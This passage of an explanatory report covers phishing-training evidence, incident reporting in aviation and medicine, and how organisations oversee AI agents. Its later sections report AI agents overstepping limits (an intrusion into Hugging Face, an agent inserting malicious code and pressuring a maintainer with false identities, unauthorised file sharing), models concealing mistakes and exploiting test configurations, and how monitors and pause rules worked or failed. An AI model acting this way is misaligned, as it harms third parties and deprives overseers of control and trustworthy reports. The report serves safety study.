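The steady rise to 56% is also evidence against treating people who click as a careless minority. *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff, 2025), a set of slides by one of the trial's researchers, tells employers to stop punishing people who fail.

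### What later studies add

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated the comparison of lectures, interactive training and no training with 12,511 people at an American financial technology company. They found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports. The difficulty of the email again mattered more. People clicked on 7% of the emails that a standard scale rated easy to spot as phishing and 15% of those it rated hard. A poster listed by CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, gives a more encouraging result from a similar comparison. People who did an interactive exercise reported phishing 37% more often than the untrained group, although the poster describes the effect as modest.

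*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by Lain's group, found that a lesson delivered later, when employees were under less time pressure, worked as well as an immediate one, and that rewards didn't help. According to Ho and colleagues, training in that study reduced failures slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reminding employees that phishing exists.

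Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Part of this gap arises because some people click more than others whatever page they see. Their jobs may involve more links from strangers, for example. After adjusting for these lasting differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

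Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so these data can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking without harm. Pages that used emotion or simple rules of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase, while pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. But each page accompanied only one email, so differences between the emails may explain part of this result.

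### The case for training

The best evidence for training concerns what people know. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies and found an average improvement of 0.75 standard deviations. The improvement was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, but 0.36 for behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval for behaviour from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval includes a large benefit as well as none, so Prümmer and colleagues' conclusion that training clearly fails to change behaviour is too strong. Much of the research also does not measure behaviour. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, and 33 measured behaviour, some by asking people what they did.

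Some field studies report much larger gains. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers more than 13,000 simulated emails sent during 2024, with the first round sent before any compulsory training. Employees who took an unsafe action had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. Unsafe actions fell by about half within six months and then levelled off, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025). Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) used three simulated emails at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees and also concluded that such exercises work.

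Making the lessons compulsory may have made a difference in the 2024 study, because many San Diego employees closed the page at once. But a fall in clicks over time is weaker evidence than a difference from a control group. Suppose a company had sent its untrained staff San Diego's vacation email in January and the login email in June. Going by the control group's results, the click rate would have dropped from 31.0% to 3.4% without anyone learning anything. Ho and colleagues criticise the Israeli study on these grounds, saying it lacked a true control group.

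Laboratory studies also differ in that their volunteers have agreed to spend time on the lesson, about 15 minutes in one experiment, and often take a test soon afterwards. Ho and colleagues cite research in which the gain in knowledge had disappeared after four or five months, and in one study after one month. They also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on training tended to have fewer security incidents. Incidents are a better measure than clicks of what an employer cares about, but organisations that train more may also spend more on other defences.

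Vendors' figures tend to be higher still. Beauceron Security's *New Research Shows Why Employees Click On Phishing Emails* says that people who clicked on a simulated email, filled in a survey and took follow-up training reduced their later click rates "by as much as 62%". That figure is the best result, not the typical one, and choosing people because they have just clicked can create an apparent improvement. If 1,000 employees each have a 10% chance of clicking on any email, about 100 will click on the first. Without training, only about ten of those 100 will click on the second, which a vendor could report as a 90% reduction.

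These results count more against training as a remedy than against the idea that people are the weakest link. Mitnick thought that well-trained staff would still be vulnerable, and a trial in which over half the staff eventually clicked supports him. The trials also give some support to the systems view, since they show that much depends on which email arrives and whether staff have time for the lesson.

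### Employees who report

The company in the experiment by Lain and colleagues also gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it throughout the 15 months. Office workers reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, and other employees reported 8% to 10%. On average, about a tenth of the reports came within five minutes of the email's arrival, and 30% to 40% came within half an hour.

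Speed matters because one early report can let the security team delete the other copies of a fraudulent email. Lain and colleagues estimated that if such an email reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably come within five minutes. That is somewhat optimistic if only eight people report it. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of getting at least one in time is 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25.

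About 68% of the reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. Software sorted most of them, and people handled about one and a half a day. In the last five months of the study, reports of real attacks led the researchers to 252 large phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. This is direct evidence that employees can detect attacks a filter has missed, and it is stronger support than the training trials for the view that people are a source of safety.

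Employees who were praised for a correct report later reported more. But everyone in that group had already spotted at least one malicious email, while the comparison group included people who had reported only harmless ones, so the praise may not explain the difference. Reporting works against fraud sent to many people because one person's alert can protect the rest. Praising reports would not help when an attacker telephones a single accounts clerk, because nobody else is there to raise the alarm.

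### Herley's 33 cents

Even good advice takes time to follow. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009), a Microsoft researcher argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Advice is worth following only if the effort costs less than the harm it prevents, or

cost of effort < Δ*p* × *H*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm a victim suffers. Security experts usually describe *H*, the worst case, and leave out how rarely it happens.

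Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year and the online population at 180 million, or 33 cents each. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that is about 2.7 minutes of a user's time (Herley's paper gives 2.6). Any advice that takes longer than that per year costs users more than it saves, even if it stops every attack. If everyone spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, or about 265 times the losses.

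The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Herley assumed that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year. If each of them also lost ten hours sorting out the damage, the limit would rise only from 2.7 minutes to about five. Banks often refunded the money too, so customers had even less reason to make the effort.

His argument is weaker for employers, who pay for both employees' time and any breach. Suppose training takes each employee half an hour a year, costing $20, and prevents a tenth of the harm from phishing. It pays for itself if phishing would otherwise cost the company more than $200 per employee a year. A firm that could lose hundreds of millions in one attack, as Marks and Spencer did, might reasonably spend $20 per employee. But cutting clicks by a tenth probably cuts breaches by much less when one success is enough and the attacker can try again. Training also uses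 up some of the limited effort that employees will put into security, which Beautement and colleagues called the compliance budget.

### Fluent emails and cloned voices

The advice to look for spelling mistakes was going out of date long before language models. Herley described how early phishing emails were full of errors, so experts told users to watch for them. When attackers began using addresses such as "paypa1.com", with the number 1 in place of the letter l, experts told users to read addresses closely. Attackers then used addresses that began with the real name, such as "www.paypal.com.evil.com", and users had to learn that the part that matters is near the end. Each new trick made the advice longer, but a message that passed the tests could still be unsafe.

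A language model removes most of the remaining clues in the writing of a phishing email. The San Diego results suggest that those clues weren't protecting people very well, since the most successful emails looked like ordinary office business about holidays and dress codes. In Beauceron Security's survey of 6,293 employees who had clicked on a simulated email, about half of the clicks were on messages that looked legitimate or resembled something the person expected. Hillman and colleagues found that personalised wording, which language models make easy to produce, attracted more clicks.

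None of these trials measured how often AI-written emails succeed. Experts at Lain's partner company wrote the emails for that trial in 2019 and 2020, and the San Diego trial used a vendor's templates. But the trials show how much attackers could gain from better emails. In San Diego, the vacation email got about 17 times as many clicks as the least effective one, while training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. If AI lets attackers write emails as convincing as the vacation one every time, the extra clicks would far outweigh the benefit of training.

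*A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training*, which covers 26 studies from 2008 to 2025, found that susceptibility to phishing after training was often still above 10%. It lists cloned voices and deepfakes, which are forged video or audio of real people, among the threats that make this remaining risk worse. A phone call has no link to inspect. Advice to listen for a mechanical tone or watch for odd lip movements would probably become outdated, as the advice about spelling did, because developers keep removing such flaws.

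Employees can judge what they are being asked for more reliably than whether the message is genuine. A request for a password, a change of bank details or a new login device is unusual enough to justify a check, however genuine the caller sounds. Advice to check these requests remains useful as forgeries improve, and the requests are rare enough that employees may have time to follow it.

### Logins that a false site can't use

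In Lain's experiment, automatic warnings shown while employees read an email worked much better than lessons. Of three groups of about the same size, one saw a short banner saying that an email looked suspicious, one saw a banner with detailed reasons, and one saw no banner. Those with no banner clicked 3,964 times, against 1,427 with the short banner and 1,289 with the detailed one, a reduction of about two-thirds. The extra detail made no significant difference.

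The company put these banners only on its simulated emails, so employees could have learned that any email with a banner was fake. In normal use, a filter would also put banners on harmless messages, and people might start to ignore the banners. A banner still works only if the employee notices it and acts on it.

A security key or passkey removes the reliance on employees to spot a fake site when they log in. The employee's device holds a secret that it never reveals. The website sends a random number, and the device uses the secret to produce a signature tied to the site's address. On a fake site, the device either has no key for that address or produces a signature that the real site will reject. A code sent by text message lacks this protection, because the employee can type it into the fake page and the attacker can enter it on the real site a few seconds later.

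Ho and colleagues suggest that hardware keys and password managers may be a better investment than more training, though they add that these tools have practical problems. Their trial didn't test either tool, so the suggestion is based on how the technology works. That argument is strong specifically when the threat is stolen passwords.

Attackers can also bypass the login. If the company still accepts a password and a text message when someone loses a key, an attacker can claim to have lost one. A caller who persuades the help desk to register a new device gets in without the employee's key. Requiring the help desk to confirm such requests with the employee's manager would make this harder. Malicious software on the computer can act after the employee has logged in. An impostor can also get an employee to email them a customer list without using a fake login page.

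### Payments that need a second channel

Payment fraud often requires no stolen password. The attacker uses a cloned voice, or a message that appears to come from a supplier, to ask an employee to send money to a new account. The usual defence is to require the employee to confirm the request through a different channel, for example by calling a number the company already has on file. The attacker then has to control both channels, and being able to imitate a voice doesn't help them intercept the employee's call.

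The large phishing trials provide little evidence of how well staff follow such rules. Lain's partner company had planned to include a simulated "CEO fraud", in which an attacker poses as a senior executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff.

How much the call-back rule helps depends on whether a convincing caller can also get staff to skip it. Suppose 100 fraudulent calls reach a company's accounts staff, and 40 of them are convincing. If staff call back nine times out of ten, whether or not they believe the caller, about four payments go out. If the caller's story about a secret and urgent deal leads convinced staff to skip the check half the time, 20 go out.

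The company can reduce this problem by having its payment software hold any transfer to a new account until a second employee, who didn't take the original call, has confirmed it. That person hasn't heard the story and is under less pressure to believe it. The rule still fails if an attacker changed the stored telephone number a month earlier, or has taken over the supplier's telephone or email. It also fails if a real director can waive it with a phone call, because an impersonator can do the same. Staff therefore need to know that they may refuse a director, and managers can rehearse that refusal with them before an attacker calls.

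## How to build resilience around operators, and whether it works

An accounts clerk can refuse a fraudulent payment only if she has time to check it, a phone number she can trust and a manager who will back her up. Someone who supervises an AI agent needs much the same things. An organisation has to arrange them before an emergency, and it has to assign authority before it runs drills, because there is little point in rehearsing how to shut an agent down if nobody on the night shift is allowed to do it.

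### The operator's job

Because of approval fatigue, the first thing to settle is how many decisions an operator should make. Some should be taken out of the job, such as judging whether a login page is genuine, which a passkey checks more reliably than a tired person does. The operator should make only the decisions that need her knowledge, and she needs enough time for each.

An operator's average workload is a poor guide to whether she has time to investigate each alert. Suppose an engineer monitors a company's AI agents for an eight-hour shift. Each alert takes her 20 minutes to investigate, and the company wants an answer within 30. Twelve alerts would fill only half the shift, but if they arrive at random, there is a 39% chance (1 − e^−0.5) that another arrives while she is investigating one. With three alerts a shift, the chance is 12%. Alerts about agents probably also cluster, because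 other agents can exploit a flaw that one agent finds, so alerts would overlap more often than these figures suggest.

An operator also needs to know what her colleagues know. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the damaged server in July 2026 hadn't heard that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in May. A searchable record of past alerts, including those that staff dismissed, would have given them a chance to connect the messages to the damaged server.

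It makes sense to let one person stop a run but require a second opinion before restarting it. If a needless stop costs $10,000 and an intrusion would cost $5 million, stopping is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a one in 500 chance of being real. If a manager complains about every needless stop, staff will soon wait until an alarm is much more likely than that to be real before they stop a run.

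### Practice without the machine

In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to the automation, such as tracking the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next.

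Doctors may lose skills in a similar way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as the doctors' workload.

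These results suggest that practice should exercise judgement as well as manual skill. However, patients lose the benefit of the AI while a doctor practises without it. When a doctor reads scans, a hospital can avoid much of this loss by having her record her opinion before the system shows its answer. This method doesn't work when the person and the machine would have to act at the same moment, so pilots practise in simulators.

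### Undoing mistakes

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It also advises them to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in a passage quoted by the technology company TinyFish.

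Reversible actions also reduce the operator's work. If an agent moves deleted files to a store it has no permission to empty, the operator can let it tidy a folder without approving each deletion, and save her attention for payments and outgoing messages. The company still has to try restoring the files from time to time, because an untested backup may not work.

The company should decide how long to keep old copies based on how long mistakes take to surface. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police and that nobody detected for 72 days. If a company kept deleted files for only 30 days, it couldn't restore a file after taking that long to notice the deletion. Backups also can't retract a message that the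 police have already read.

### Rehearsing failures

A rehearsal can be as simple as a group talking through an invented emergency. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also recommended exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

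An organisation can talk through an emergency to check whether people agree about who is in charge, but it also needs drills to check whether the stop command works. In these drills, somebody uses the command on a harmless agent, preferably at night and without warning. Summer Yue would have learned from such a drill that she couldn't stop her email agent from her phone.

Drills can also show where a person is the wrong safeguard. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If an agent can do serious damage in two minutes and the fastest engineer needs ten to stop it, more practice won't make the engineer fast enough. The company has to slow the agent down, limit what it can reach or let software stop it.

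### Blameless review and just culture

After a failure or a near miss, an organisation depends on the people involved to describe what happened. Blameless review encourages them to speak openly by ruling out punishment. Software companies adopted the practice widely in the 2010s, though the idea came from accident research.

"Just culture" is a related idea that still allows punishment. Reason argued in the 1990s that staff won't trust an organisation that punishes honest errors or one that tolerates outrageous behaviour. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, later divided behaviour into three kinds, each with its own response.

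| Behaviour | Example from someone who approves an agent's actions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Means to refuse a deletion but clicks the wrong button | Support the person and move the button |
| At-risk behaviour | Skims requests because nearly all are harmless and the whole team skims | Coach the team and cut the number of requests |
| Reckless behaviour | Knows the agent could erase customer records and turns off approval to leave early | Discipline |

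The reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason, while the person who skims has stopped noticing the risk or thinks it is worth taking. A common check is to ask whether others with the same training would have done the same thing in that position. If most would have, punishing one person won't make the next one safer.

Under this scheme the outcome shouldn't affect the response, since someone who clicks the wrong button is equally careless whether the folder contained old drafts or the company's accounts. In practice, managers usually apply the categories after they know the outcome, and hindsight bias can make a habit look reckless. Sidney Dekker has therefore argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior matters more than where it is. Staff have less to fear from a panel that includes people who do the same job than from an executive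 who has to explain the loss to shareholders.

Danish air traffic control provides evidence that fear of punishment discourages people from reporting problems. A 2001 law promised controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the promise can't explain the whole increase. But controllers had clearly seen many more problems than they had reported.

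### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had mistaken permission to approach for permission to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there in October and narrowly missed the ground, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that the lesson stayed within United.

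In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme. The FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. Two experienced analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroys the original report after processing. Selected reports go into a public database without identifying details.

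Filing a report can also save someone from a penalty. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

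The first condition is roughly consistent with just culture, but it excludes deliberate shortcuts, even ones that everyone takes. Rasmussen describes such shortcuts as the small steps by which work drifts towards danger. Someone who reports one is still protected by confidentiality but is not promised a waiver. Accidents are also excluded, so the outcome affects whether someone qualifies for a waiver, contrary to the theory of just culture.

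By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports. It took in about 400 a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Analysts had issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. In an article by the business aviation association NBAA (2012), the system's director said it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in its first million reports. She also credited those reports with prompting the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

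People may be filing more reports because the form is easier to use or because they want the waiver, so the growth in reports doesn't mean that flying became more dangerous. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a page in an online aviation safety reference, advises caution about statistics based only on these counts. NASA also can't order anyone to fix a hazard.

The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people aboard an airliner and an army helicopter, shows how much that last limit can matter. The NTSB found afterwards that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The people with the power to change the routes did not act on these warnings in time. A National Academies review concluded in November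 2026 that the FAA and the army had not done enough to identify and address the recurring risk, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that some weaknesses remained 21 months after the collision, including a conflict over the altitudes required on the routes.

### Reporting AI incidents

AI has nothing comparable to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Companies, governments and researchers collect some reports, but they use different definitions and can't require one another to act.

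On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other American agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits or oversight its operator imposed. A "control near-miss" is an event that stops short of this but poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking don't count as uninstructed.

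In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, says the maintainer refused and investigators found no harm. In ordinary language this was a near miss, but under the American definition it was very likely an incident, because the agent had already crossed its limits. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, separates incidents that cause harm from hazards that could, so it would presumably call the same event a hazard. Nobody can sensibly add together totals from different organisations until they agree on such terms.

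Mandatory reporting has gaps too. California officials said OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face fell outside the state's reporting requirement, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons. The brief recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, independent investigation of the most serious cases, and trials of safe harbour protections for companies that report early and candidly. Mandatory reporting and legal protection can work together, as they do in Denmark.

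OpenAI started its own scheme in September 2026. Any employee can flag cases where a model departed from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). More complex cases have no deadline. The first six reports included models that concealed mistakes and agents that shared files without permission. OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026).

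The scheme gives other developers something to learn from, and it is much faster than most official investigations. But OpenAI employs the person who reports, and it also investigates the case and decides what to publish. In aviation, pilots report to NASA because its independence avoids that combination of roles. An employee who wants to report a colleague's or manager's decision has more reason to hesitate than a pilot writing to NASA.

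A reporting system run by the largest developers would also miss many agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that covers open models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model may never see what it does on other people's computers. The affected user is then most likely to notice a failure, so a reporting system needs a way for users to send reports and someone to read them.

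A reporting system can protect those who report from punishment without keeping everything secret. A new FAA order keeps certain voluntary safety information from public disclosure, because companies might otherwise withhold it. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, the order excludes reckless conduct, deliberate falsification and possible crimes, and lets the FAA publish findings without names. An AI reporting body could protect and publish information on the same terms, although removing a company's name may not hide its identity when only a few companies train the largest models.

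### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices. Testers must check that the environment is sealed before every test, confirm that the task is solvable, and write down which targets and actions are in scope. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), which become false if somebody leaves a connection open.

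In Anthropic's internal hacking tests, a monitor blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

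On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious test need not stop. Under the company's new rule, doubt alone would be a reason to pause it, but someone must still answer the page and decide to do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls fully autonomous shutdown an eventual goal, and says the company is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. Paging several teams makes an answer more likely, but each may assume that another is handling the alert, so one person should have the final decision.

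These measures take substantial computing power, time and staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jessica Hebenstreit criticized OpenAI for not founding and funding a public group to develop better practices.

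A monitor can correctly flag a problem and still fail to prevent it, as happened with Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge every environment its monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the models' behaviour in its incidents.

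The company froze changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments and returned those only after repairs. It is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Stricter criteria will help if reviewers were careless, but they will also lengthen the queue, and haste may have caused some of the mistakes. The company could have a second reviewer check a random sample of dismissed warnings. If 4 out of 40 turned out to be valid, it could estimate that about 10% of all dismissed warnings were valid. That estimate would be far more useful than a count of the warnings staff had cleared.

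Anthropic reports that models exploited several faulty configurations in recent internal tests, but that none of these led to a compromise outside the test environment. The new measures have little other track record yet, so the best evidence comes from fields that made similar changes decades ago.

### Flight crews

In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while his crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 people. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but hadn't pressed the point. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management, which trains captains to ask for information and junior crew to challenge them. United began its programme in 1981.

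Eight years later, one of United's DC-10s lost all its hydraulic controls in flight. The captain brought in an off-duty instructor from the cabin, and the crew used engine power to steer the plane to an emergency landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived. The captain credited the training, though one crew's success can't show what an untrained crew would have done.

Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved better in simulators or on flights. The reviewers couldn't determine whether it had reduced accidents, because crashes were already rare and airlines were also buying better aircraft and warning systems.

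Surgery offers a better test because deaths are more common. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied American veterans' hospitals that had adapted the training for operating theatres. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% at 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at 34 that hadn't yet had the training. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, and the trained ones started with a somewhat higher death rate, so they had more room to improve. The study is still good evidence that practice in speaking up can save lives. But the programme included months of preparation and follow-up and encouraged teams to hold briefings with checklists, so the result doesn't show that a single afternoon's course would work.

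### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the expected blood loss. The team goes through them aloud at three points, so that people introduce themselves and raise concerns before the first cut. The first large study, by Haynes and colleagues (2009), covered eight hospitals in eight countries. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. *Surgical checklists* gives relative reductions of 47% for deaths and 36% for complications.

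The UK and Canada then made checklists compulsory. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after 101 Ontario hospitals introduced them. Their study included more than 100,000 patients in each period, making it far larger than the first study, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
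| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,360 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. This rules out an effect as large as in the first study, but not a smaller benefit that could still matter. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

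The most likely reason for the difference is that many teams in Ontario filled in the form without having the conversation. Hospitals there reported almost perfect compliance, but nobody observed whether teams stopped to talk. In the first study, local leaders introduced the checklist with help from the researchers, and the teams knew somebody was watching. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* found poor compliance when researchers watched operations. A checklist done badly may even do harm if a surgeon takes the ticked boxes as proof that somebody did the checks.

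The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. Its hospitals had volunteered, and it had no control group, so other improvements made at the same time could have contributed to the result. Ontario's patients had much lower recorded rates of death and complications, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario study also used administrative records, which miss many complications.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one American study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and seven other infection measures showed no significant change. Testing nine independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold gives a 37% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing has changed.

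AI developers can learn from Ontario to ask for evidence that a check was done. Anthropic's outside testers could easily tick a box saying that the environment is sealed without checking, but it would be harder for them to produce a record of a failed attempt to load an outside web page.

### High-reliability organisations and Sagan

An organisation with good checks and honest reports may still not learn enough to prevent a disaster. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to learn enough, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. Leaders put safety first, people with different jobs checked one another's work, and crews trained constantly. In an emergency, decisions passed from the highest-ranking person to whoever knew most.

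On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flights if he saw danger. In one well-known case, a seaman on the Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the planes already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day they praised the seaman at a ceremony, so everyone on the ship could see how its leaders treated someone who admitted a mistake.

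The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces, which had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes. If organisations could learn to prevent accidents, these forces should have done so. No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, but Sagan found many more close calls than the official record indicated.

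During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The figure was probably a bear. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway and flash his lights to stop them. The alarm was a safety device, which supports Perrow's argument that each extra safeguard can interact with the rest in ways nobody planned.

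Sagan gave several reasons why the forces learned too little from such events. Officers feared blame and left embarrassing facts out of reports. Secrecy kept units from learning from each other, and commanders had an incentive to present a close call as proof that the safeguards worked. These are also reasons to have confidential reports and outside investigators, so his evidence is strongest against organisations that investigate themselves.

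La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had never claimed accidents were impossible. They had described what unusually reliable organisations did, without promising that it would always be enough. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, but they still disagree about how to interpret a near miss. The officer on the runway could be evidence that people recover from faults, or that only luck prevented something much worse. To decide which, a researcher would need to know how often similar faults occurred and how often somebody caught them, information the missing reports would have contained.

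The carrier crews in the Berkeley group's examples can also practise the same landing thousands of times, while AI developers may have a new model within months that behaves differently from the last one. Lessons about who may stop a run should carry over to a new model, but familiarity with how an agent normally fails may not.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a company runs *n* independent exercises and has no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, it is about

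*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean exercises, the true rate may therefore still be as high as 1%. A company that wanted to exclude rates above 1 in 10,000 would need 30,000 exercises without a failure. If one of them failed, the limit would rise to about 1.6 in 10,000.

In Anthropic's July search, about one run in 23,500 led to an intrusion. At that rate, a company that ran 300 tests would see no intrusions nearly 99% of the time, whatever it had done about safety. It would need about 70,000 runs without an intrusion to show that its rate was lower.

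The runs also have to be independent and resemble the conditions that matter. Three hundred runs of one scenario with the same engineer on call are weak evidence about a different scenario or a night shift. If the company changes the model halfway through, the earlier runs may also be weak evidence about the new one.

Showing that a measure improved safety takes even more data. A company would need about 47,000 runs before introducing the measure and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Large AI developers can run that many automated tests of a model, but serious emergencies that people have to handle are far too rare to evaluate this way.

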